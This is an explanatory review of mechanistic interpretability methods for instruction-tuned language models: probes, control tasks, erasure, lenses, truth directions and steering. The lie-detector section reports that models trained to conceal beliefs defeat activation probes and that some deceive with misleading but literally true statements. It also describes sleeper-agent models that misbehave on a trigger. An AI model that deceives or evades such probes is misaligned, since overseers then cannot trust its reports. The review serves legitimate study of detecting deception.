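# Mechanistic interpretability of instruction-tuned language models around 2023

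## Instruction-tuned models and what it means to look inside them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the intermediate values in a trained neural network represent and how they produce its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, likened it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, and worked on toy networks with at most two layers. Around 2023, researchers began to try this on chat-style language models with billions of parameters, because the weights of several such models had just become available outside the companies that trained them. These models answer requests written in ordinary English, but nobody wrote the procedure they use to do so. It was produced by training and exists only as a very large collection of weights.

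### From tokens to logits

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which receive text as tokens. Tokens are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA, the family of models that Meta released to researchers in February 2023, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA* that its tokenizer splits every number into single digits. This matters for arithmetic because a price such as 3.50 enters the network as separate symbols, and no single token represents its value.

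A lookup table, the embedding matrix, turns each token into a vector. In the smallest LLaMA model, which has 6.7 billion parameters and goes by the name 7B, that vector is 4,096 numbers long. It then passes through 32 layers. Each layer has two stages, a set of 32 attention heads followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), and neither stage overwrites the vector. Every head and every MLP layer computes something from the vector as it stands and adds the result to it. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream, and the heads and MLP layers that add to it are the model's components. An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and position for a given input. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two stages of layer $l$ at position $i$ in this way,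 leaving out a rescaling step before each:

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h} \text{Attn}^{l,h}\big(X_{\le i}^{l-1}\big), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^{l}\big(x_i^{\text{mid},l}\big)$$

The $X_{\le i}$ in the attention term stands for the residual streams at all positions up to and including $i$. Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at each position it can draw on. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, and a function called softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. The head then uses these weights to form a weighted sum of "value" vectors from those positions, and adds a linear function of that sum to the current residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that the query and key matrices determine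 where information comes from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what information is moved. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, the neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result back to the original length.

After the last layer the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the whole computation ends in a single line:

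$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{Norm}\Big(e + \sum_{l,h} a^{l,h} + \sum_{l} m^{l}\Big)$$

Here $e$ is the embedding of the last token, $a^{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$ at that position, and $m^l$ is the output of the MLP layer. In LLaMA, Norm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity of Transformer Layers*, write that scaling as a vector $s$, multiplied in entry by entry, and the formula then splits into one term per component:

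$$\text{logits} = W_U(s \odot e) + \sum_{l,h} W_U(s \odot a^{l,h}) + \sum_{l} W_U(s \odot m^{l})$$

LLaMA 7B has 1,057 such terms, one for each of its 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers and one for the embedding. For any prompt, a researcher can calculate how much each term added to the logit for "Yes".

These terms are not a reliable ranking of importance, for two reasons. The scaling $s$ depends on the whole sum, so a change in one term rescales all the others. More seriously, a head's output also feeds into every later layer, so a head can add almost nothing to the logits directly and still determine the answer through later components.

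### Example answers and human feedback

A pretrained model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text, which for LLaMA 7B was about a trillion tokens. Given a question, it produces whatever is likely to come next in a document, which might be an answer or more questions. Instruction tuning trains the model further to answer the question or follow the instruction in the prompt.

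In the simpler kind of training, developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to predict the responses token by token. The other kind uses human feedback. People compare the model's answers, developers train a second network (a reward model) to predict which answer people will prefer, and they then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Meta used both for Llama 2 Chat, starting with 27,540 example answers and then running repeated rounds of feedback (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). In those rounds, Meta sampled several answers and trained on the best-scoring ones, and it also used proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It kept collecting new comparisons because a reward model fitted to an earlier version's answers becomes unreliable once the answers change.

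Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) made Alpaca at Stanford University in March 2023 by training LLaMA 7B on instructions with answers, without a human-feedback stage. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people and used them as examples in prompts to text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, which generated 52,000 more for less than $500. Training took three hours on eight A100 processors and cost under $100. In a blind comparison judged by the five student authors, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and text-davinci-003's won 89, which surprised Alpaca's developers. Alpaca still made many things up. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

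The Stanford group said they made Alpaca because researchers lacked access to instruction-following models. In early 2023 the well-known ones, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, were closed. Outsiders could send prompts and read replies, but only the makers could record or change activations, and every method of mechanistic interpretability requires at least recording them. The group released Alpaca's weights as a "weight diff", a file of differences that users add to LLaMA's weights, and the project's page, *Stanford Alpaca*, restricts them to research. Vicuna was also open to outsiders. *IterAlign* (2024), a paper on tuning methods, describes it as a LLaMA model tuned on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared online, again without human feedback. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and researchers could finally examine the internals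 of a model that had gone through the full process, which used over a million human annotations.

### A price between two bounds

To study how a model follows an instruction, it helps to choose one that a few lines of code could also carry out. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, devised such an instruction for Alpaca. The prompt contains the instruction "Please say yes only if it costs between 1.30 and 8 ...", followed by an amount. The correct output is a single token, "Yes" for 3.50 dollars and "No" for 9.50 dollars. The amounts and bounds vary at random from 0.00 to 9.99. Wu and colleagues kept the gap between the bounds within 2.50 to 7.50 dollars because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside that range, and they wanted to explain something the model could actually do.

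More than one algorithm solves the task. A program could check whether the price exceeds the lower bound, check whether it falls short of the upper bound, and say yes if both hold. It could also find the midpoint of the two bounds, here 4.925, and say yes if the price lies no further from it than half the gap, here 3.625. The price 3.50 is 1.425 away from the midpoint, so the answer is yes; 9.50 is 4.575 away, so the answer is no. The two programs agree on every possible input, and no amount of testing from outside could tell which of them Alpaca resembles. (Wu and colleagues found evidence for comparisons with the bounds.)

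### Observation and intervention

A researcher who looks inside Alpaca while it does this task might ask any of three questions. The first is what information is present, such as whether some activation differs systematically between prices above the lower bound and prices below it. The second is which parts affect the output, so that a different value there would have led to a different answer. The third, and most demanding, is what algorithm the parts carry out together. People often confuse these questions, and much of the argument in this field comes from someone answering one and claiming to have answered another.

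Recording activations helps show what information is present. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations. Even if a probe on a middle layer of Alpaca tells almost perfectly whether the price exceeds the lower bound, this does not establish that Alpaca makes the comparison on the way to its answer. Later layers may not use the information the probe picked up. The probe may be making the comparison itself, since the digits of both numbers are in the prompt and a flexible enough classifier can compare them. The result may also partly reflect correlation, because the price is above the lower bound whenever the right answer is yes, so an activation that tracked only the final answer would still carry some information about the comparison. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that badly designed early probes seemed to extract more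 from random word vectors than from trained ones.

To find out whether part of a network affects the output, a researcher has to change an activation, run the rest of the network from there, and compare the new output with the original. This kind of experiment is barely possible on a brain, but a researcher who has the model's weights on their own machine can do it in a few lines of code, repeat it exactly, and apply it to any number in the model.

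Knowing which twenty heads Alpaca needs for the price task doesn't establish how those heads divide the work. Observation is even weaker evidence here, because the bounds determine the midpoint, so a probe might recover the midpoint from a network that never uses it. A particular intervention can distinguish a program that compares the price with each bound from one that uses the midpoint. In a prompt where the price is too low, we can replace the activations that supposedly encode whether the price is above the lower bound with those from a prompt where it is. If the network makes two comparisons, the answer should flip to yes, because the original price is already below the upper bound. This flip doesn't follow from the midpoint program, which has no variable for whether the price is above the lower bound.

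Wu and colleagues object to observational methods because nothing guarantees that their explanations match the causes of the model's behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods up to mid-2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also warn that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than having identified the mechanism behind it.

### Directions and superposition

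Researchers must choose what to measure or change in a model, whether they are observing it or intervening on it. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are a poor choice because nothing distinguishes them from other directions. Elhage and colleagues observed that one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that connects to it, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. The same is not true of the neurons inside an MLP layer, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.

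Under the linear representation hypothesis, a feature corresponds to a fixed direction $\phi$ in the space of possible activations, rather than to a single coordinate. A feature here is a property of the input or the computation that the model represents in its activations. The dot product $\phi^{\top}h$ measures how strongly the feature is present in an activation $h$, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$, which is called steering, should shift the model's behaviour to match. In the strong version of the hypothesis, every feature works like this, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. In the weak version, only some features do. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version in the success of linear probes and steering. They also list counterexamples, including networks that do arithmetic by nonlinear means and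 features spread over several interacting subspaces of more than one dimension. They regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, so a method that assumes it may work well on one property and miss another entirely.

A second hypothesis, superposition, is that models represent many more features than they have dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more if they need only be nearly at right angles. Using these extra directions causes interference, since a measurement along one direction picks up a little of every other feature active at that moment. Space in the residual stream is certainly in demand. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model a hundred times as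 many neurons as dimensions have added their output to it. Superposition would also explain why single neurons so often respond to several unrelated things, but that pattern does not prove it. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others from 2024 in which such neurons appeared even though the features did not outnumber the neurons. In practice, an intervention along one direction may disturb features it was not meant to change.

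### Two communities and one name

The methods for this kind of research came from two groups of researchers who for some years rarely read each other's work. One group studied language. Barez and colleagues trace its work to the 1980s and early 1990s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks learn representations spread over many units and Jeffrey Elman followed the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. Probing became popular between 2016 and 2019. Researchers trained probes on successive layers to see whether they could recover syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length, and they argued at length about what a successful probe showed.

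The other group, Chris Olah and colleagues, published studies of the visual features inside image classifiers. In March 2020, at OpenAI, they began a series of articles on "circuits", small sets of connected features that together do a recognisable job. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for this work. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he did so to distinguish it from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a classification and which many researchers had come to distrust. The approach was new in computer vision. Several of those involved then moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to language models, where other researchers had been pursuing much the same goals for years.

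Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability came from outside language research, often because they worried that AI might cause a catastrophe. Until mid-2023, they published mostly on blogs and forums. The older research community complained, with some justification, that they were reinventing existing work. For example, one popular guide credited activation patching, which replaces part of an activation with its value on another input, to a 2022 paper, although two groups had used it in 2020.

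In 2026 Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, described these scattered communities as increasingly converging under one term. A year earlier, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) had reported that academics had still not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic". Part of the difficulty is that the word has no settled meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses: the search for causal mechanisms, any inspection of a model's internals, anything the newer community produces, and all of AI interpretability. Barez and colleagues use a strict definition, which requires an analysis to examine the model's internals and establish causes by intervening on them. A probe alone does not meet this definition, but it can if researchers then use the direction it finds to change what the model does.

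## Probing and steering: reading a property from activations and writing it back

Probing is simpler than the other methods in this field, since the classifier is small enough to train on a laptop. A linear classifier also gives researchers a direction in activation space that they can use for steering. Both techniques, and many of the objections to them, predate chat-style models.

### A probe for the price task

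Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Alpaca's activations distinguish prices above the lower bound from prices below it. The researcher writes a few thousand price prompts and labels each one $y=1$ if the price exceeds the lower bound and $y=0$ if it doesn't. The researcher then runs Alpaca on each prompt and records the residual stream at one layer and one token position, which gives a vector $h$ of 4,096 numbers. The last token of the prompt is a common choice of position, since vectors at tokens before the price contain no information about it.

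Logistic regression then turns each vector into a probability:

$$\hat p(h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the direction $w$ and the offset $b$, 4,097 numbers in all, to minimise the average penalty over the $n$ labelled prompts:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log \hat p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\hat p(h_i)\big)\Big]$$

Alpaca's weights stay fixed. The researcher measures the probe's accuracy on held-out prompts and usually repeats the process at every layer to see where accuracy rises.

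The meaning of a probe's score depends on the prompts. If no price in the data lies above the upper bound, "above the lower bound" and "the answer is yes" are the same label, and a probe that detects only the answer scores 100 percent. If half the prices lie below the lower bound, a quarter between the bounds and a quarter above the upper one, such a probe scores 75 percent, so only a score well above that suggests the probe reads more than the answer. A probe can also use the size of the price, since prices below the lower bound tend to be low. Pairing the same amounts with different bounds addresses this, because 3.50 is then above the lower bound in some prompts and below it in others.

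If the probe now reaches 98 percent accuracy, a linear function of Alpaca's activations evidently separates the two cases. Two familiar doubts remain about whether the probe, rather than the model, computed the property and whether later layers use it. Researchers have developed a different test for each.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how well a probe can predict labels that the model has not encoded. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real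 task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real tags and 71.2 percent on random ones, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer improved accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points, while its gain of more than 20 points on random tags came from memorisation. Shrinking the layer to 10 units lowered the score on random tags to 80.6 and left the score on real tags at 97.2. Dropout, the usual way to keep probes simple, did not reliably increase selectivity.

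Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about which layer best represents a property. Probes on ELMo's first layer had slightly better tagging accuracy than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

Other researchers agreed that probes need a baseline but objected to this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that under random tags "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so the control task rewards pure memorisation and does not resemble language. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that also counts how complex a probe must be to achieve it. On this view, a property that takes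 a complex probe to extract is less plainly encoded than one a simple probe can find.

Researchers still use control tasks after those arguments, but now design them to test for the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover an answer when patched in. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat this control on AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing). The average margin is 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

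A control for the price task could assign a random label to each of the 1,000 amounts from 0.00 to 9.99. If a probe learns those labels well, it can memorize a label for each amount, so its success at the real comparison is weak evidence about Alpaca.

A stricter baseline uses an untrained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. In the paper's equivalent test, a simple probe on BERT, a transformer from 2018, predicted the sentiment of film reviews with some success even though the network's weights were random. This worked because random weights transform the input but preserve some of its information. The digits in a price prompt would presumably remain recoverable too. The paper proposes comparing every finding with results from the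 same architecture under random weights, a convincing test that takes little effort.

### Erasing a property

Even a selective probe may have found something that the rest of the network ignores. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting the information and watching what the model then did. For a probe with a single direction $w$, the deletion subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

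$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Removing one direction is seldom enough, because a new probe trained on the remaining activations will often find the property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeatedly trained a probe and removed what it found, until no linear probe beat always guessing the most common label by more than a point. They applied this to BERT and measured how often it still predicted the right word, compared with removing the same number of random directions.

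| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After random removal | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

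The part-of-speech result is the clearest. Erasing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while random removal lowered it by less than 5. Accuracy recovered fully when Elazar and colleagues supplied the tags as an extra input and retrained the output stage. A probe easily detects the start of a phrase, but BERT predicts words just as well with that information erased. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much erasure reduced BERT's accuracy.

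The dependency labels (which give each word's grammatical relation to another word) deserve less weight than the large drop suggests. Erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, which leaves little information of any kind, and random removal did almost as much harm. These figures also come from runs in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, the drop from erasing phrase boundaries was only about a point.

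Erasure is easier to interpret when it harms performance than when it doesn't. Alpaca might still answer correctly after someone erased "above the lower bound" from a middle layer at the last position, because the digits would remain at earlier positions, where later attention heads could retrieve them and repeat the comparison. Barez and colleagues note that redundant representations can preserve a behaviour, so unchanged performance does not establish that the information was unused. They also warn that erasure is imperfect and may remove other properties too, which makes drops in performance harder to interpret.

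### Lenses

A probe is something extra that a researcher trains. The model already has a readout of its own, the unembedding matrix, and the logit lens applies that matrix early. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. For an activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, and leaving out the rescaling step, it computes

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

which is roughly what the model would predict if it skipped all the remaining layers. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B. The correct continuation, C, enters the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and climbs to first place by the end. On the price task, the lens could give the layer at which "Yes" overtakes "No", although it would not reveal how Alpaca got there.

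An intermediate layer doesn't necessarily use the format that the output layer expects. The tuned lens, from Belrose and colleagues, therefore learns a correction for each layer, $W_U(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$, trained to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This gives more sensible readings in early layers, but it also biases the lens toward the final answer, so it may miss the intermediate steps a researcher wants to see. Barez and colleagues report evidence that the tuned lens misses these steps more than the logit lens does.

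In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which instead measures how much a small change in an activation would alter the final residual stream, at the same position and all later ones. They average that sensitivity over many prompts and use the result to translate the activation into tokens. The lens works best in the middle of a network, roughly 38 to 92 percent of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it can express only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Its vectors also work for steering, while those from the other two lenses mostly do not.

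### The search for a truth direction

By 2022, many people wanted above all to read from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Models repeat common misconceptions, and human feedback may teach them to write falsehoods that raters miss. If activations encode this separately from what the model writes, a probe could check the output. However, an ordinary probe requires labels, and people cannot supply them for questions they cannot answer.

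Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It takes a yes-or-no question such as whether cats are mammals and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$). The model processes both texts. The method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and does likewise for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect which word comes last. It then trains a linear probe $p$ to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

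$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would minimise this term, so the second term penalises outputs near 0.5. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The loss doesn't specify which end of the direction is "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the better one.

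Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. Excluding T0, which had been trained on most of the test tasks, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. They also tested UnifiedQA, a model fine-tuned to answer questions, by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

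That looks like a model whose activations contain the right answer while its output is wrong, but a footnote in the paper weakens this interpretation. A prefix of correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the misleading prefix may have hurt UnifiedQA because it was unusual rather than because it was misleading. Burns and colleagues also said they had not tested any model that was actively lying.

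### What else could satisfy the loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) disputes the central assumption that few features other than knowledge are consistent under negation. For any yes-or-no feature of the questions, $f(q)$, such as whether the question contains the letter z, the probe defined by $p(x^+) = f(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - f(q)$ achieves the minimum loss of zero. The first term of the loss is $[f - (1-(1-f))]^2 = 0$, and the second term is also zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero.

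The theorem does not show that training will find such a probe, or that it can be linear. To test this, they added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest, then ran the prompts through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. CCS and two simpler clustering methods dropped to 50 percent accuracy in classifying the reviews' sentiment. The clustering methods separated the prompts by the added word instead. CCS did the same with perfect accuracy in a substantial share of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values.

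A more realistic version added a line saying, at random, that a character called Alice "thinks it is positive" or negative. The methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. An instruction-tuned version of Google's T5 model gave similar results, although Alice had to repeat her opinion several times for the effect to be as clear. In a third experiment, the prompts described only Alice's general attitude, and nearly half of the CCS probes still learned her view on the questions that attitude affected.

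Burns and colleagues found that taking the direction of greatest variation in the differences between paired activations gave 70.1 percent accuracy, almost as good as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that CCS's consistency loss contributes little, and that CCS and the clustering methods all find whichever feature is most prominent. On a clean dataset, that feature may well be the correct answer. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to suppress distracting features by grouping the activations and normalising within each group. This helps when the distraction is an irrelevant word such as "banana" in the prompt, but it does not solve the problem of separating what a model represents as true from what it represents a character as believing.

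Probes trained with labels also had problems. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained small neural networks on labelled statements about several topics and tested them on a topic left out of training. On LLaMA's 33-billion-parameter model, the rebuilt probes were 81 to 83 percent accurate on scientific facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated the same kind of facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53 and 60 percent. The probes had therefore learned something that negation does not reverse in the way it reverses truth.

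### True and false in Llama 2

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded to these failures by building better data. They wrote sets of simple, uncontroversial statements, with a fixed template for each set: cities and their countries, Spanish words and their English meanings, comparisons of numbers, and negated versions of the first two. They ran the statements through the pretrained Llama 2 models, not the chat versions, and recorded activations at the punctuation mark that ends each statement.

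The results on negated statements suggest that the earlier probes may have learned word association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated with or without a "not" between them, so a probe that learned this association from affirmative statements would give exactly the wrong answer on negated ones. Likewise, the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigns to the text correlates with truth at 0.85 for the plain city statements but at −0.63 for the negated ones. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy elsewhere, as it should if the opposites cancel such features out. With the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with more than 95 percent accuracy, which is hard to explain by shallow features such as word association.

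They also changed how to compute the direction. Logistic regression finds a boundary that separates the classes, and if some other feature overlaps with truth, it will tilt the boundary to avoid the interference. The tilted direction classifies well but is no longer the direction along which truth varies. Marks and Tegmark's alternative is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones:

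$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

To compare the two, they added each direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones, then checked whether the model labelled the statement TRUE or FALSE. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats a false statement as confidently as a true one. With directions from the city statements and their negations, tested on Spanish translations in the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference in means scored 0.85 for turning false to true and 0.97 for the reverse. Logistic regression scored 0.33 and 0.52, and CCS 0.31 and 0.73. All three classified the translations about equally well, so accuracy did not predict which direction the model would respond to.

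A direction that changes whether a model treats a statement as true may not represent truth itself. Marks and Tegmark also computed a direction from nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token. This direction was poor at classifying true statements, but it scored 0.70 when used to make the 13-billion-parameter model treat false statements as true, a result they could not fully explain. Likelihood and truth correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so a direction for one may also work for the other. They add that statements this simple cannot distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

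In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose one way next-token prediction could produce a truth direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false, so a model that recognises which kind of text it is reading can better predict what follows. They reproduced this in a one-layer transformer, which first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false along a line. On this account, the direction tracks the kind of document the model is reading, which fits the Alice case uncomfortably well.

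### Lie detectors in 2026

Farquhar and colleagues predicted that the confusion between a model's knowledge and a character's would persist, and so far they have been right. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions in the role of people with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 human-reviewed responses. They tested eight probes from earlier work on these responses. Many failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same persona, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the persona itself.

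*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When a prompt told a model to lie, two activation probes and two other kinds of detector all did better on more capable models. Both probes did much worse on 13 models that had learned through training to conceal a belief. On those models, only a judge that reads the model's written reasoning still did well, with 0.82 balanced accuracy, partly because the study had used that same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) finds that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, which a detector of false statements isn't designed to catch.

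Probes do much better when the question is narrower. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2024 by MacDiarmid and others on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave badly whenever a trigger appeared, such as a particular year. A direction computed from a few generic question-and-answer pairs, such as whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, even though the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. This probably worked because the trigger splits the model's activations into two clusters so far apart that many directions would separate them. The method might work less well on a model that acquired a hidden goal in some other way. Still, a probe used as an alarm only needs to be accurate, whether or not the direction it finds causes the behaviour.

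### Adding a direction

Marks and Tegmark's intervention was already a form of steering. In general, a researcher computes a direction $v$, chooses a strength $\alpha$, and at every step of generation replaces the activation at some layer with

$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

The weights do not change, so setting $\alpha$ back to zero restores the original model. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the activations in the opposite direction. The value has to be large enough to have a visible effect, but if it is too large, it moves the activations so far from anything in training that the text becomes incoherent.

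Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, were among the first to probe and steer instruction-tuned models, working with LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna. They trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head, using questions with answers labelled true or false. Most heads were of little use for telling true answers from false ones, so they kept only those with the most accurate probes. During generation, they shifted each of these heads' outputs towards its average for true answers, in proportion to how much that output normally varies in that direction.

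Li and colleagues measured the effect on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to elicit popular misconceptions. Alpaca's score rose from 32.5 to 65.1 percent, but the model became less helpful. The benchmark counts a refusal to comment as truthful, so a strong enough push makes the model avoid false statements by saying very little, and they had to tune the strength to balance truthfulness against helpfulness. The gain is large for such a small change, but it is less clear that it came from a representation of truth, since a direction for caution would also have raised the score.

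Later in 2023, researchers applied the idea to properties other than truth. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues gave chat models pairs of prompts that asked for opposite conduct, such as acting as an honest or a dishonest person, and took the main direction of difference between the resulting activations. They used these directions to monitor honesty and to alter it. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 Chat multiple-choice questions about a behaviour such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Each question appeared twice, with a different answer letter at the end, so subtracting one activation from the other cancelled almost everything except the choice. They averaged these differences to get a steering vector, the same difference in means that Marks and Tegmark used, and added it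 at every position after the user's prompt. This shifted the model's behaviour in both open-ended and multiple-choice answers, and it had an effect even on top of fine-tuning or a system prompt.

Work since then has mostly extended this recipe. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, automates it. A language model writes the contrasting prompts from a plain English description of a trait, such as "evil", sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, and the difference in activations gives the trait's direction. Chen and colleagues found that when fine-tuning changed a model's character, its activations had moved along the matching direction. They could also reduce the change by steering towards the bad trait during training and removing the added vector afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training builds less of it into the weights. Zhang, Zhang and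 colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, survey more than 200 papers on uses of interpretability, and treat steering as the second half of a procedure that begins with finding the right component.

Prompting, though, is a simpler way to control a model than steering. *AxBench* (2025) compared the two on Google's Gemma 2 models over a large set of concepts that the output was supposed to express. Prompting beat every steering method, and fine-tuning came second. For detecting whether a concept was present in a text, the plain difference in means was among the best methods, ahead of the features that sparse autoencoders find without labels. So there is little reason to steer a model toward behaviour that an instruction would also produce. The case for steering is stronger where instructions don't work, as in the fine-tuning experiments, or where someone wants to adjust a trait by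 degrees.

Steering can also test whether a probe's direction has any causal influence. However, Barez and colleagues caution that a direction found on one set of prompts often fails on another, and that steering along it may change several features at once or work through pathways the model does not normally use.

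## Activation patching: testing which parts affect the output

Steering adds a vector that a researcher constructed, often at a strength the model would never produce. Activation patching inserts an activation that the model computed on another input, so the effect of patching is better evidence of how the model normally uses that activation.

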